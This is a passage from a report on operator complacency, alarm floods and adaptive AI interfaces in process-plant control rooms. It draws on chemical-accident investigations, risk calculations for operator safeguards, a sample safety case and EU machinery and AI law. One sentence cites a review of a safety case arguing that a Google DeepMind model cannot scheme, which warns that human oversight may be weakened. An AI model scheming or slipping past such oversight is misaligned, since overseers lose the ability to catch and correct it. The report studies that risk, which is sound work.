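The CSB named the release onto the ground as the cause. Contributing factors included poor automatic protection against overflow, ineffective procedures for abnormal situations, the flood of alarms, and failure to learn from earlier incidents. The CSB suggests that the night shift might have traced and stopped the overflow if there had been fewer alarms. That is reasonable, but the accident cannot show how likely they would have been to succeed, because they also had misleading gauges, an incomplete handover and very little time.

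The refinery's alarm policy relied on a single monthly average, which could also hide a day like this. Spread over 30 days, 3,712 alarms add less than one alarm per ten minutes to the average. According to a later CSB summary, the refinery now analyses alarm floods daily as well as monthly, and reviews each case in which a control desk exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes.

An adaptive interface might have grouped alarms with a common cause and linked the rising level in the fuel-gas drum to the valve the board operator had opened half an hour earlier. This would have been much more useful than just shortening the alarm list.

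But suppressing alarms automatically would also have been risky. A configuration error had already disabled the control-room alarm for a flammable-gas detector near the drum, and there is no evidence that anyone in the control room knew naphtha was escaping onto the ground. Software that hid thousands of alarms would make it harder to notice one that was missing by mistake.

Software that learned from operators' usual responses might also have recommended the wrong action. Board operators routinely asked colleagues outside to drain vessels with high levels, which normally worked. This time, the operators needed to stop the naphtha at its source because it was entering the drum faster than the closed drain could remove it.

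The changed water gauge is the closest of these examples to what an adaptive interface might do. A reading of 69 per cent now meant something different, but operators still relied on the old meaning. The refinery made that change only once, during maintenance, and still failed to explain it. An interface that revised its own thresholds could create the same problem repeatedly.

### A restart with unchecked controls

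At the Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, the main failures came before the operators began supervising the process. On 28 August 2008, the plant was restarting a unit after a long maintenance shutdown and a change of control system when a chemical reaction ran out of control in a vessel that treated residues. The CSB (2011) found that the vessel built up too much pressure and exploded, killing two workers and injuring eight.

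Safety+Health's *CSB issues final report on Bayer blast* reports that Bayer was under pressure to resume production and restarted the unit too early. Investigators found inadequate training, departures from the written start-up procedure and faulty equipment. In EHS Today's *CSB*, the CSB's chairman criticises Bayer for starting up with unchecked computer controls and bypassed safety interlocks, which are automatic devices that block an unsafe step or stop equipment when conditions become dangerous.

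These findings concern preparation and are not evidence that the operators had become complacent. The operators had also had little time to get used to the new controls working well.

An adaptive interface might have given less experienced operators more guidance and displayed a prominent warning for as long as an interlock was bypassed. However, a learning interface would have had little relevant data after a long shutdown and a change of controls. Operators would also have had to learn a new control system while the interface was still changing. A checklist that prevented the restart until engineers had tested the controls would have been a simpler and more reliable safeguard.

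### Telling complacency from other causes

The Texas City operator did not compare inflow with outflow. He had a misleading level reading, separate screens for the two flows, no training in the calculation, too much work and too little sleep. Any of these could explain why he missed the imbalance, which might otherwise look like complacency, and each has a different remedy.

| Problem | Evidence from the accidents | What might help |
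|---|---|---|
| Misleading instruments | The level on the screen at Texas City fell as the tower filled | A second type of level measurement and an automatic shut-off |
| Alarm overload | About 52 alarms every ten minutes at Toledo | Fewer alarms, with related ones grouped together |
| Fatigue | 29 consecutive 12-hour shifts at Texas City | Limits on consecutive working days |
| Thin staffing | One person running three units during a start-up at Texas City | A second board operator |
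| Poor training | Findings at Texas City, Marshall and Institute | Simulator practice with rare faults |
| Complacency | Would require evidence that operators skipped a check they knew how to make and had time for | Practice with automation that fails |

Complacency may be one of several problems that occur together, but an investigator should still look for direct evidence of it. A missed fault alone is not enough, because a tired or badly trained operator could miss the same fault while trying hard to find it.

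The accidents also differ in how much the operators relied on automation. In Marshall and Toledo, the operators responded to alarms but misunderstood the situation. Neither case resembles the laboratory experiments in which volunteers stop checking a task because a computer has been doing it well. Texas City comes closer, because the operator trusted an instrument reading that showed the level falling, but he controlled much of the start-up himself.

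### Hindsight and the disturbances nobody investigates

People who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how easily others could have foreseen it (hindsight bias). Anyone who reads about Texas City after the explosion knows that the level reading was false and that the flows were the evidence to trust. The board operator had to decide which readings mattered without knowing that an explosion was coming. Similarly, an investigator with months to study the alarms at Toledo can pick out the crucial one from 3,712 others.

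One way to reduce this bias is to examine what people did in similar situations that ended well. The CSB's comparison of 19 start-ups, for example, shows that running the tower too full was common practice, so the crew on the day of the explosion had not been unusually reckless. It also shows that the practice was dangerous long before anyone was hurt.

Most accident reports cover only cases in which supervision failed, and many of the disturbances that operators caught leave no public record. Without a count of those successes, nobody can calculate how often supervision fails or how much a particular lapse increases the risk.

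Suppose a group of plants has 1,000 serious disturbances, of which 10 become accidents. Investigators find that operators had skipped an important check in 8 of the 10. To judge whether skipping the check is dangerous, they also need to know how often operators skipped it in the other 990 disturbances.

| Operators skipped the check in | Accident rate when they skipped it | Accident rate when they made it |
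|---|---|---|
| 792 of the 990 disturbances they caught | 8 in 800 (1%) | 2 in 200 (1%) |
| 99 of the 990 disturbances they caught | 8 in 107 (7.5%) | 2 in 893 (0.2%) |

The ten accident reports would be identical in both rows. In the first row, the accident rate is the same whether or not operators skip the check, while in the second it is more than 30 times as high when they skip it.

Accident investigations rarely describe cases in which operators succeeded, but the Toledo investigation includes one. In November 2019, during another upset at the refinery, operators opened the same valve as in 2022, and naphtha overflowed by the same route into the fuel-gas drum, but they closed the valve before the liquid reached the furnaces and boilers. The outlet at the bottom of the gas plant's tower was open in 2019 but closed in 2022, so the 2022 overflow was faster and left operators less time to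 respond.

The CSB treats the 2019 incident mainly as a warning that the refinery should have acted on by adding automatic protection. That is fair, but operators also caught the disturbance. A plant that left this out of its records would underestimate its operators, though it might leave the hazard in place if it recorded nothing else.

A plant could collect more of these cases by searching its own control-system data for every time a level or pressure passed a set limit, whether or not anyone was hurt, and recording how operators noticed the problem and what they did. It would need to choose the limits carefully. BP had a program for recording when units ran outside their limits, but nobody had set a limit for high level in the Texas City tower, so the program could not record the repeated overfilling.

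### Does "complacency" explain anything?

The safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argue that "complacency" can rename an error without explaining it. An investigator might say that an operator missed a failure because of complacency, then cite the missed failure as evidence that the operator was complacent. This argument is circular, and no evidence could show it to be wrong. It also makes investigators less likely to ask further questions, because the operator's attitude already seems to be the cause.

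Moray and Inagaki objected to blaming operators for every missed failure. Dekker and Hollnagel went further and questioned whether automation complacency explains behaviour at all.

The Toledo accident shows why their criticism matters. A board operator told the CSB that he saw the evening's events as a "normal upset" and thought "we can get this". Calling that complacency would add little to the facts that the day had been full of upsets, that operators had recovered from a similar overflow in 2019, and that managers had decided that afternoon to keep the crude-oil tower running. Those facts suggest specific changes, such as a pressure limit at which operators must stop the tower, rather than a general instruction to be less complacent.

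Defenders of the concept, including Raja Parasuraman, reply that researchers can define complacency by how people monitor a system and measure it separately from whether they miss a failure. The AutoCAMS records of volunteers' checks are one such measure, because researchers can use them to detect too little checking even when the automation is right. Defenders also argue that the attention account predicts when complacency will occur, and that an experiment could prove the prediction wrong.

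The reply is convincing for experiments like these, where researchers know which checks were necessary and can see whether people made them. Even in these experiments, though, complacency does not explain why some volunteers made every necessary check and still accepted bad advice.

The criticism applies more strongly to accident reports. Investigators usually know which valves an operator moved and which alarms the operator acknowledged, but they may not know which readings the operator looked at or how the operator interpreted them. To support a finding of complacency, they would need records of the operator's checks over many ordinary shifts, a standard for how often someone with the same workload should have checked, and evidence that the instruments were good enough for those checks to reveal the fault.

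## Counting the operator as a safeguard

Accident reports do not show how often operators succeed, but engineers need a figure for this when they decide how much automatic protection a vessel should have. Many use layer of protection analysis. Chambers (2020) explains in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* that they take an event that could start an accident and work out how much the risk must fall to meet a target frequency. They can express the reduction required from a safeguard as its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when needed.

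The rules for including operators in this calculation come from plants with conventional alarms, and applying them to an adaptive interface takes some interpretation.

### When an operator's response counts

A safeguard counts in the calculation only if it is independent of the event that started the trouble and of the other safeguards. According to the consultancy Process Improvement Institute (2011), it must also be able to stop the accident, and the plant must maintain it and show that it is as reliable as claimed.

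After the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in 2005, British regulators and companies applied these ideas to alarms in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*. The document treats an alarm as a chain of four parts: a sensor, the device that announces the alarm, the operator and the equipment the operator uses to respond. If the chain shares a part with the cause of the disturbance or with another safeguard, the simplest course is not to count it as a safeguard.

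The operator also needs enough time to notice the alarm, diagnose the problem, plan a response and carry it out. If the separator's level is rising by 2 percentage points a minute, it takes seven and a half minutes to go from the alarm at 70 per cent to the trip at 85 per cent. An operator who takes one minute to notice, three to diagnose and two to have a colleague close a valve by hand leaves a minute and a half for the level to stop rising. The fuel-storage guidance advises engineers to allow for inexperienced operators and for experienced ones who have never seen that alarm, as may well happen at a well-run site.

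Operators should be familiar with the response to a safety-related alarm. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, cites industry guidance that each of these alarms should have a simple written response that never varies. The alarm should have the highest priority and stay in view while it is active. An adaptive interface could break these conditions by moving the alarm to a secondary list or recommending different actions on different days. Designers would have to exempt any alarm that the plant counts as a safeguard.

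Whether the separator's high-level alarm counts depends on what made the level rise:

| Cause | Does the operator's response to the alarm count? |
|---|---|
| A surge from the wells | Yes, if there is enough time and the operator knows what to do |
| A jammed outlet valve | Only if the operator can stop the level another way, such as by throttling the wells |
| A stuck level sensor | No, because the alarm uses the same sensor |
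| The operator left the outlet valve in manual | Not for the same operator, in the simplest analysis |

Process Improvement Institute (2026) gives a similar example, in which operators fail to switch away from a storage sphere before its level gets too low. The ordinary level alarm does not count as a safeguard because the level indication is part of the cause. An alarm from a separate transmitter might count, since it would leave operators more than 60 minutes to switch.

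### Where the figure of 0.1 comes from

Engineers usually assume that an operator's response to an alarm fails at least one time in ten. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* classes an alarm that reduces risk by a factor of up to ten as a low-integrity safety function. If a plant claims a larger reduction, the whole chain, including the operator, becomes a safety instrumented system and must meet the much stricter standard BS EN 61511. *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety*, a trade article on American criteria, gives the same usual limit.

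Some guidance allows operators more credit. HSE's guidance on control systems gives 0.1 as the typical probability that an operator will fail, and 0.01 as the best that exceptional design, training and monitoring may achieve. The fuel-storage guidance accepts claims below 0.1 only after a formal assessment. It rejects any claim that a safeguard involving an operator reaches the second of the standard's four integrity levels, which requires a failure probability below 0.01.

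The figure of 0.1 is a convention, and a plant can use it without measuring its own operators' performance. Logerot (2022), in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, asks whether plants do enough to ensure that the response has a 90 per cent chance of success. The Health and Safety Laboratory (2016), part of HSE, notes that the standard contains little or no guidance on including human factors in the calculation.

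Human reliability analysis is a way of estimating the figure for a particular task. The analyst breaks the task into steps, chooses a general error probability for each and adjusts it for conditions such as time pressure or poor labelling. If errors in the steps are independent and nobody recovers from them, the chance that the response fails is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)

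Suppose an operator on the separator has a 1 per cent chance of missing the alarm, a 5 per cent chance of misdiagnosing the problem, a 2 per cent chance of planning the wrong response and a 2 per cent chance of carrying out the response wrongly. The total chance of error is about 10 per cent. If the operator gets used to accepting an AI's diagnosis and the chance of misdiagnosis rises to 25 per cent, the total rises to 29 per cent. Even if the AI eliminated every error in the other three steps, the total would be 25 per cent.

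An analyst who lowers the estimate on the grounds that AI reduces the operator's workload needs evidence from the task in question. Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, report simulator experiments with conventional automation at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. More automation sped up some responses, but it did not consistently reduce workload and sometimes increased it.

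### The separator in numbers

Suppose the separator has 0.1 dangerous disturbances a year, or one every ten years, all of a kind for which the operator's response counts. If the operator and the trip fail independently,

accidents a year = disturbances a year × chance that the operator fails × chance that the trip fails

| Situation | Disturbances a year | Operator fails | Trip fails | Accidents a year |
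|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional interface | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| AI makes the operator complacent | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.0003 |
| AI also cuts disturbances to a third | 0.033 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| One bad signal always misleads both AI and operator | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

With the conventional interface, the expected accident rate is one in 10,000 years. Complacency triples that rate, and the AI would have to prevent two-thirds of the disturbances to bring it back down. The AI might do this by steadying the process, but an interface that only rearranges the screen has less scope to prevent them. If it did, operators would face a real disturbance only once in 30 years, and lack of practice could make them even more likely to fail.

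The tenfold increase in the last row assumes that the bad signal is present in every disturbance. A more realistic case is that it affects a share *s* of them, and that the operator fails with probability *p* in the rest. The overall chance that the operator fails is then

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *p*

Suppose the AI halves the operator's ordinary failure rate, from 0.1 to 0.05. If a shared bad signal misleads both of them in 10 per cent of disturbances, the overall failure rate is 0.145, which is worse than without the AI. The benefit disappears once that proportion passes about 5 per cent. The AI's average accuracy would not reveal this, because the overall failure rate depends on whether the operator can still see the error when the AI is wrong.

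The separator's trip limits the damage because it has its own sensor. If the trip relied on the same signal as the AI and the operator, a bad signal would make all three fail together. In the extreme case where the signal was always bad, the plant would have an accident every ten years.

### Three aids, one safeguard

A supplier would almost certainly get the accident rate wrong if it listed the AI's diagnosis, its alarm filter and the operator's check as three safeguards that each fail one time in ten. Multiplying those probabilities together with the trip's would give one accident in a million years, a rate 100 times lower than the original estimate.

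Advice affects the separator only when someone acts on it, and an alarm filter only changes what the operator notices. Both are part of the same chain as the operator, running from sensor to valve. The fuel-storage guidance takes a similar approach to written procedures, which can make a safeguard more reliable but do not count as separate safeguards because they cannot detect a hazard or act on it. Better advice might justify a lower error probability for the diagnosis step, but the whole chain can still be credited with no more than a tenfold reduction in risk unless it meets the stricter standard.

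The operator's check adds little if the operator has only the information the AI used. The fuel-storage guidance questions whether a checker would notice an error that the first person missed. If both use the same faulty information, the check has no benefit. People may also take less care when they know someone will check their work.

The guidance sorts checks by how dependent the checker is on the first person, but gives no probabilities. THERP, a method of human reliability analysis from the nuclear industry, supplies some. If a checker working alone would fail with probability *p*, the chance of missing an error that the first person has already made rises to (1 + 19*p*)/20 with low dependence, (1 + 6*p*)/7 with moderate dependence and (1 + *p*)/2 with high dependence. For two people who would each fail one time in ten:

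| Dependence | Checker misses the first person's error | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% |
| Low | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | 23% | 2.3% |
| High | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 100% | 10% |

THERP describes people, so applying it to a person who checks an AI is only an analogy. By that analogy, an operator who reads the AI's diagnosis beside evidence the AI also selected belongs near the bottom of the table, and one who compares the diagnosis with separate flow readings belongs higher up.

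Theoretical work on human-AI teams often avoids this problem by assuming independence. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) treats the human's and the AI's judgements as independent once the facts of the case are fixed, but accepts that this may not hold in many real deployments. Engineers also lack data to correct the assumption. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists dependency among the important gaps in the data for human reliability analysis.

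A check based on different physics is more convincing. *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), a report by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) on trials of how it might assess AI, describes a system for sorting nuclear waste. AI identifies items from camera images, and a detector that does not use AI then measures their gamma radiation. Bad lighting could cause the AI to misidentify an item without affecting the detector. Similarly, a weight or pressure measurement on the separator could reveal a faulty level reading.

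### When learning outdates the evidence

Tests of whether operators catch the AI's mistakes go out of date when the software learns and starts to make different ones. The plant then has to retest, but it is hard to decide how much.

*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for ONR, explains why engineers cannot test only the part of a machine-learning model that changed. In conventional software, they can usually show that a correction has not affected the rest of the program, but retraining a machine-learning model can introduce errors that seem unrelated to the new data. For software that keeps learning in service, engineers would have to show that every change it could make is safe. Adelard considers this likely to be infeasible in most cases, so it would restrict such software to uses where the plant can tolerate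 anything the software might do.

Freezing the software solves only part of the problem. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many applications depend on models from outside suppliers, who may update them without notice. The plant may also change after the model is frozen. If the wells begin to produce more water, the separator may behave in ways that were rare in the training data.

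The same reasoning applies when a company moves an interface to another site. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) emphasises that safety arguments about machine learning are meaningful only within the wider system and its operating context. A second separator may have a slower outlet valve that leaves its operator three minutes instead of seven and a half.

Repeating every test after every change would quickly become impractical. ONR suggests assessing what each change could affect and retesting accordingly. That works for occasional, clearly described updates, but if an interface keeps adjusting itself, nobody would have a list of changes to assess.

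### Should the operator count at all?

People can respond to situations that no designer foresaw. An operator may recognise a combination of faults that is missing from the procedures, or notice that a level sensor has stuck. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2017) argues that people can also diagnose false alarms and prevent unnecessary shutdowns. They can weigh conflicting goals too. If a crew is working near the flare, an operator might throttle the wells early to avoid sending gas there, although this reduces production.

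These are good reasons to keep an operator, but they do not justify a particular amount of credit. A fault that nobody foresaw has no written response and no drill, so the operator's response to it does not meet the usual conditions for credit. Improvising can also make matters worse, as it did when a board operator at Toledo opened a valve to protect a compressor. The factor of ten covers operators who fail to stop a disturbance, but not harmful actions such as this, for which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also reports a shortage of data.

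Some companies give operators no credit because their error rates are so hard to measure, according to Process Improvement Institute's 2011 paper. AI strengthens the case for this policy, since a plant may have to estimate an error rate that changes with the software. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), reviewers of a safety case for one of Google DeepMind's AI models found that the developers had not specified what human oversight would consist of in practice, and warned that automation bias, alert fatigue and time pressure could weaken that oversight. The safety case concerned advanced general-purpose AI, but a plant that simply writes "operator monitors AI" in its risk assessment has the same problem.

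If the operator is not counted as a safeguard, the separator needs more automatic protection. To keep the accident rate at 0.0001 a year, the trip would have to fail only one time in 1,000 instead of one in 100. Alternatively, the plant could add a second trip that fails one time in ten, provided the two share no sensor, logic or valve.

Automatic protection also has weaknesses. A technician might miscalibrate both trips in the same way, and more trips mean more false shutdowns. If the extra trip shut the separator down unnecessarily once every five years, and each restart had a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a serious accident, the restarts alone would add 0.0001 accidents a year, as much as the original risk. HSE's *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports* calls for detailed inspection wherever a safety instrumented system is the only means of reducing a risk.

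Withdrawing credit could also lead a plant to neglect its operators. HSE expects more training, testing and maintenance for alarms that count as safeguards than for ordinary ones. A manager who sees that the calculation gives operators no credit may cut their simulator sessions, even though they still have to handle restarts and unfamiliar faults.

For a hazard like the separator's, where a reliable trip is practical, it is better to design the automatic protection as if an operator using AI would fail, while still training the operator to handle the hazard. The plant could later claim credit for the operator as a safeguard if tests supported it. Where no automatic system can do the job, for example because someone has to find and isolate a leak by hand, the plant must rely on people and needs those tests from the start.

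### A safety case for the separator's interface

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the method to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Lee and colleagues divide a safety case into claims, the evidence for them and the arguments that connect the two.

Adelard identifies three claims that could justify using AI: the plant can tolerate the AI's failures, other parts of the system prevent those failures from causing harm, or the AI removes more serious risks than it adds. On the separator, the plant could use the first claim for changes to the layout and the second for advice about faults. The third would require good evidence of the AI's benefits, which a new system does not yet have.

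Recent trials offer only partial models. ONR's trials covered weld inspection and nuclear waste, and used software that stopped learning before it entered service. An international project came closer to a control room. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that the project's participants developed a mock safety case for AI that monitors nuclear power plants in real time.

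For the separator, a case might contain these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What would reopen the question |
|---|---|---|
| The trip works whatever the interface does | Separate sensor, logic and valve; regular trip tests; failed attempts to alter the trip through the interface | A new data connection or shared part |
| Every permitted layout shows what operators need to catch wrong advice | Inspection of each layout; trials with operators | A new layout, or a fault that requires another reading |
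| Operators reject wrong advice and take over in time | Takeover tests in a simulator | Failed or slower takeovers |
| The approved software is the software in use | Version records and a lock on unapproved changes | Any update, including a supplier's |
| The plant still resembles the one in the tests | Comparison of current flows, pressures and alarm rates with the test data | New wells, equipment or procedures |

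The claim about the trip matches a criterion in *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), under which changes made through learning must not be able to bypass separate safety logic. The claim is also the easiest to test, because engineers can inspect the connections without predicting what the AI will do.

The plant could let the interface choose only among eight layouts that engineers have already checked. The interface might learn which layout helps most during a surge. It could add copies of useful readings, but could not move or hide the readings for the level, the two flows and the valve position, or any alarm that counts as a safeguard. The model that diagnoses faults would change only through approved updates.

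This would allow the software to learn a little in service, because engineers would only need to show that all eight layouts were acceptable, without predicting which one it would choose. But acceptable layouts are not necessarily useful. As Adelard notes, a random number generator would also be harmless if all its possible outputs were safe. The plant would still have to show that the adaptive interface worked better than a good fixed screen.

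One screen would serve as a fixed fallback display, showing the main readings without relying on the adaptive software. Operators could switch everything else to a fixed layout with one key, and would work that way for one shift a month to stay familiar with it. The fuel-storage guidance already calls for a procedure to follow when a control screen freezes or goes blank.

The interface should also switch automatically when its advice may be unreliable. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a proposal for electricity grids in which an AI alerts operators in advance when its confidence is low. Adelard warns that such confidence values are at best approximations, and that engineers should not treat them as probabilities. A simpler check would use the flows, since for a vessel of constant cross-section

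expected rise in level = (liquid in − liquid out) / cross-sectional area

If the flows imply a rise of 2 percentage points a minute but the level reading has not moved for a minute, at least one instrument is probably wrong. Conventional software could then withdraw the AI's advice and alert the operator.

In the takeover tests, operators would face a jammed valve that the AI reports as a surge, a stuck sensor that it does not report, and a surge during which the adaptive screen freezes. They would pass if, on the first attempt, they kept the level below 85 per cent.

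For each type of fault, the plant would need 29 successes in a row, or 61 runs with no more than two failures, to show with 95 per cent confidence that operators fail no more than one time in ten. A weld-inspection system in ONR's trials has an equivalent target of detecting at least 90 per cent of serious defects with 95 per cent confidence. Real disturbances could not supply enough evidence about operators, because one separator would take 290 years to produce 29 of them.

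The runs should involve many operators, since 29 successes by one expert would reveal little about the others. Sites with the same interface could pool their results. Operators in a simulator expect something to go wrong, so they will probably do better there than on a quiet night shift. Failing the tests would therefore be good evidence against giving credit, while passing them would be weaker evidence in favour.

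**Triggers for reassessment.** Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, a proposal for robots and other autonomous systems, suggest measuring how far a system has moved from the conditions under which it gained approval. If *B* is the approved range of conditions and *S*(*t*) is the state of the system at time *t*, the distance is

Δ(*t*) = the smallest distance from *S*(*t*) to any point in *B*

It is zero while the system stays within the approved range. Eide and Holt accept that no single number can measure this in practice, so a plant would have to track several measures.

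Suppose that in the approval tests operators opened the valve-position display before accepting at least 80 per cent of the AI's diagnoses, and water made up 20 to 50 per cent of the liquid from the wells. If operators later open the display only 72 per cent of the time, the plant might suspend the advice and repeat the takeover tests. If water rises to 60 per cent, the software and the operators may be performing as well as before, but the approval no longer covers the operating conditions. Eide and Holt recommend a new approval in that case rather than tighter restrictions on the system.

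They would also confirm a single bad result before lowering a system's approved performance, because a faulty measurement could have caused it. One slow takeover in a simulator could therefore lead to a repeat test. But if an operator follows wrong advice during a real disturbance and the trip has to act, the interface should return to its fixed layout immediately while engineers find out why.

Where the AI's reliability is uncertain, ONR recommends starting with stricter controls and relaxing them with experience. The separator's interface could start with one fixed layout and show the AI's advice only after the operator has entered a diagnosis. The plant would then have a record of how often the operator and the AI were each right before it allowed the screen to adapt.

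## What law and official guidance require

To take credit for its operators in a risk calculation, a plant needs evidence that they respond in time. The law may require similar evidence before an adaptive interface goes into use, depending on what the software is for, how the supplier sells it and what kind of plant buys it.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, is the main law for machines sold in Europe. It replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027 and binds manufacturers, including companies that build machines for their own use. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, governs some other industrial systems directly.

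### What manufacturers must build into an interface

Under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers must reduce operators' fatigue and psychological stress to the minimum possible. One principle they must follow is "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which fits the vigilance research that Bainbridge cited. They must also make information easy to understand and avoid overloading operators with it.

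Another principle is "adapting the human-machine interface to the foreseeable characteristics of the operators". It also applies to machines with "self-evolving behaviour", meaning behaviour or logic that changes as the machine runs. A fixed screen can suit the people who will use it, so manufacturers do not have to supply an interface that adapts by itself. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must communicate its planned actions to operators, including "what it is going to do and why". For example, the INCLUSIVE woodworking machine might display a message that it is about to simplify the screen because the operator's measured strain has risen.

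The rules on controls may restrict adaptive screens more. Operators must be able to use each control "without hesitation or loss of time and without ambiguity". A touchscreen that moves its buttons would have trouble meeting this requirement if it slowed people down as the adaptive menus did. They must also be able to read, from where they work, any indicator they need for safe operation. A manufacturer therefore couldn't let software hide such an indicator, but the manufacturer's own risk assessment largely determines which indicators are necessary.

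The rules for control systems are stricter. The manufacturer must set the limits of each safety function in advance, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules if doing so could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A self-evolving control system must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. The risk assessment must include hazards that could foreseeably arise as the machine's behaviour evolves as intended.

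Manufacturers must also make it possible to keep two kinds of record. The first logs interventions and new versions of safety software, and covers five years. The second contains data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, and covers one year. Both are only for showing a national authority, on request, that the machine complies. They might show why an emergency brake did not engage, but not whether the operator had looked at the display beforehand.

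None of these requirements mentions complacency or loss of skill. One, in the chapter on maintenance, requires manufacturers to limit the need for operators to intervene. This protects operators from moving parts but also gives them less practice, the problem Bainbridge described.

### When the screen has no safety function

An adaptive screen that comes with a machine has to meet the general requirements on ergonomics, controls and information, whether or not it performs a safety function. Software that a plant buys separately may not have to. The Machinery Regulation defines machinery as an assembly with a drive system and at least one moving part, and covers separately sold software if it fulfils a safety function. A control-room display program with no safety function would probably fall outside both definitions. The oil-water separator is mainly a vessel, so it probably isn't machinery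 either, although a compressor beside it is.

The regulation also excludes mobile offshore units, as well as nuclear machinery whose compliance might undermine nuclear safety.

For the machines it covers, the EU's machinery law requires an outside organisation to check machine learning only when the software is "ensuring safety functions". According to the recitals, which explain the reasons for the law, this check is needed because self-evolving systems depend on data, are opaque and act with some autonomy. The recitals exempt software that cannot learn or evolve. Manufacturers can normally assess compliance themselves for an adaptive screen that has no safety function.

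It is less clear how the regulation treats a model that engineers trained once and then froze, because it came from machine learning but does not evolve in use. Official guidance may eventually settle such questions. However, the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) show that in April 2026 the group was still drafting its non-binding guide to the regulation, with AI among the main subjects.

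A plant that adds an adaptive screen to an existing machine may also escape these rules. Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on a manufacturer's duties. A digital change can qualify, but only if it creates or increases a risk that requires new guards, protective devices or measures to keep the machine stable or strong. A screen that made operators less attentive would increase the risk but might not require any of these.

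### How human oversight will reach machinery

The AI Act contains more specific duties on human oversight, but they no longer apply directly to machinery. Annex I of the Act lists EU product laws in two sections. For products in Section A, the Act's requirements for high-risk AI apply alongside the product law. For products in Section B, the product law itself has to incorporate those requirements. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

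The same regulation requires the European Commission to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that the European Parliament or the Council can block. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's requirements on:

- the design of high-risk systems, including human oversight, accuracy and risk management
- quality management and the keeping of logs
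- monitoring a system after its sale
- reporting serious incidents.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI that keeps learning to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. This kind of feedback loop resembles the problem of an alarm that stays demoted because operators no longer see it. If the delegated acts carry the requirement over fully, manufacturers of high-risk machinery will have to address such loops.

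The list does not include Article 26, which requires organisations using other high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Machinery manufacturers will therefore have to make oversight possible, but the delegated acts need not oblige employers to provide people who can do it. National law may fill some of this gap, because the Machinery Regulation allows countries to set their own requirements for protecting workers who use machines.

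Until the Machinery Regulation has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act. A product that complies with an official European standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, had appeared. Manufacturers still had no official standard for designing human oversight.

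### Less paperwork or weaker protection?

The manufacturers argue that the two laws duplicate requirements. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, gives the example of an AI system that detects people near a machine in its explanation *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Both laws could have applied to this system, so the manufacturer might have needed one assessment of the AI component and another of the complete machine, with different authorities interpreting similar rules differently. Under the new arrangement, a single assessment should be enough. EUROGIP notes that the aim is to reorganise the duties without removing them, but that the result will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

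Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, give the critics' reply on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation. They describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person, so the driver has to brake. Without suitable records, neither the driver nor a safety representative could find out whether the sensors, the training data or the software had failed. Ståhl and Romani argue that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicate work, and that nobody yet knows exactly how the Machinery Regulation will incorporate its safeguards. Standards cannot fill a gap in the meantime, because they explain how to meet legal duties but cannot create them.

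As critics point out, the Act already allowed companies to combine some assessments. The 2026 regulation itself lists three provisions that let companies include AI risks in their existing risk and quality systems. This weakens the case for moving machinery, although two sets of authorities could still have disagreed even if companies had combined the paperwork.

The critics' claim that protection was lost immediately is weaker, because the requirements for high-risk AI in products had not started to apply when the amendment took effect. The amendment postponed them to August 2028 for products in both sections. Protection for machinery will fall behind only if the delegated acts are late or require less. Even if those acts copied every required safeguard, they would not fully answer the forklift driver's complaint, because the existing Machinery Regulation reserves its records for authorities.

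The rules that apply first are also in dispute. Some organisations asked for a delay to the Machinery Regulation's cybersecurity requirements, which include the five-year software log. The European Commission told its expert group in April 2026 that it did not foresee a delay. ETUC, the trade union confederation, opposed a related request to postpone outside assessment of machines that use AI for safety functions, because it considers that assessment crucial to workers' safety.

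### Awareness of automation bias

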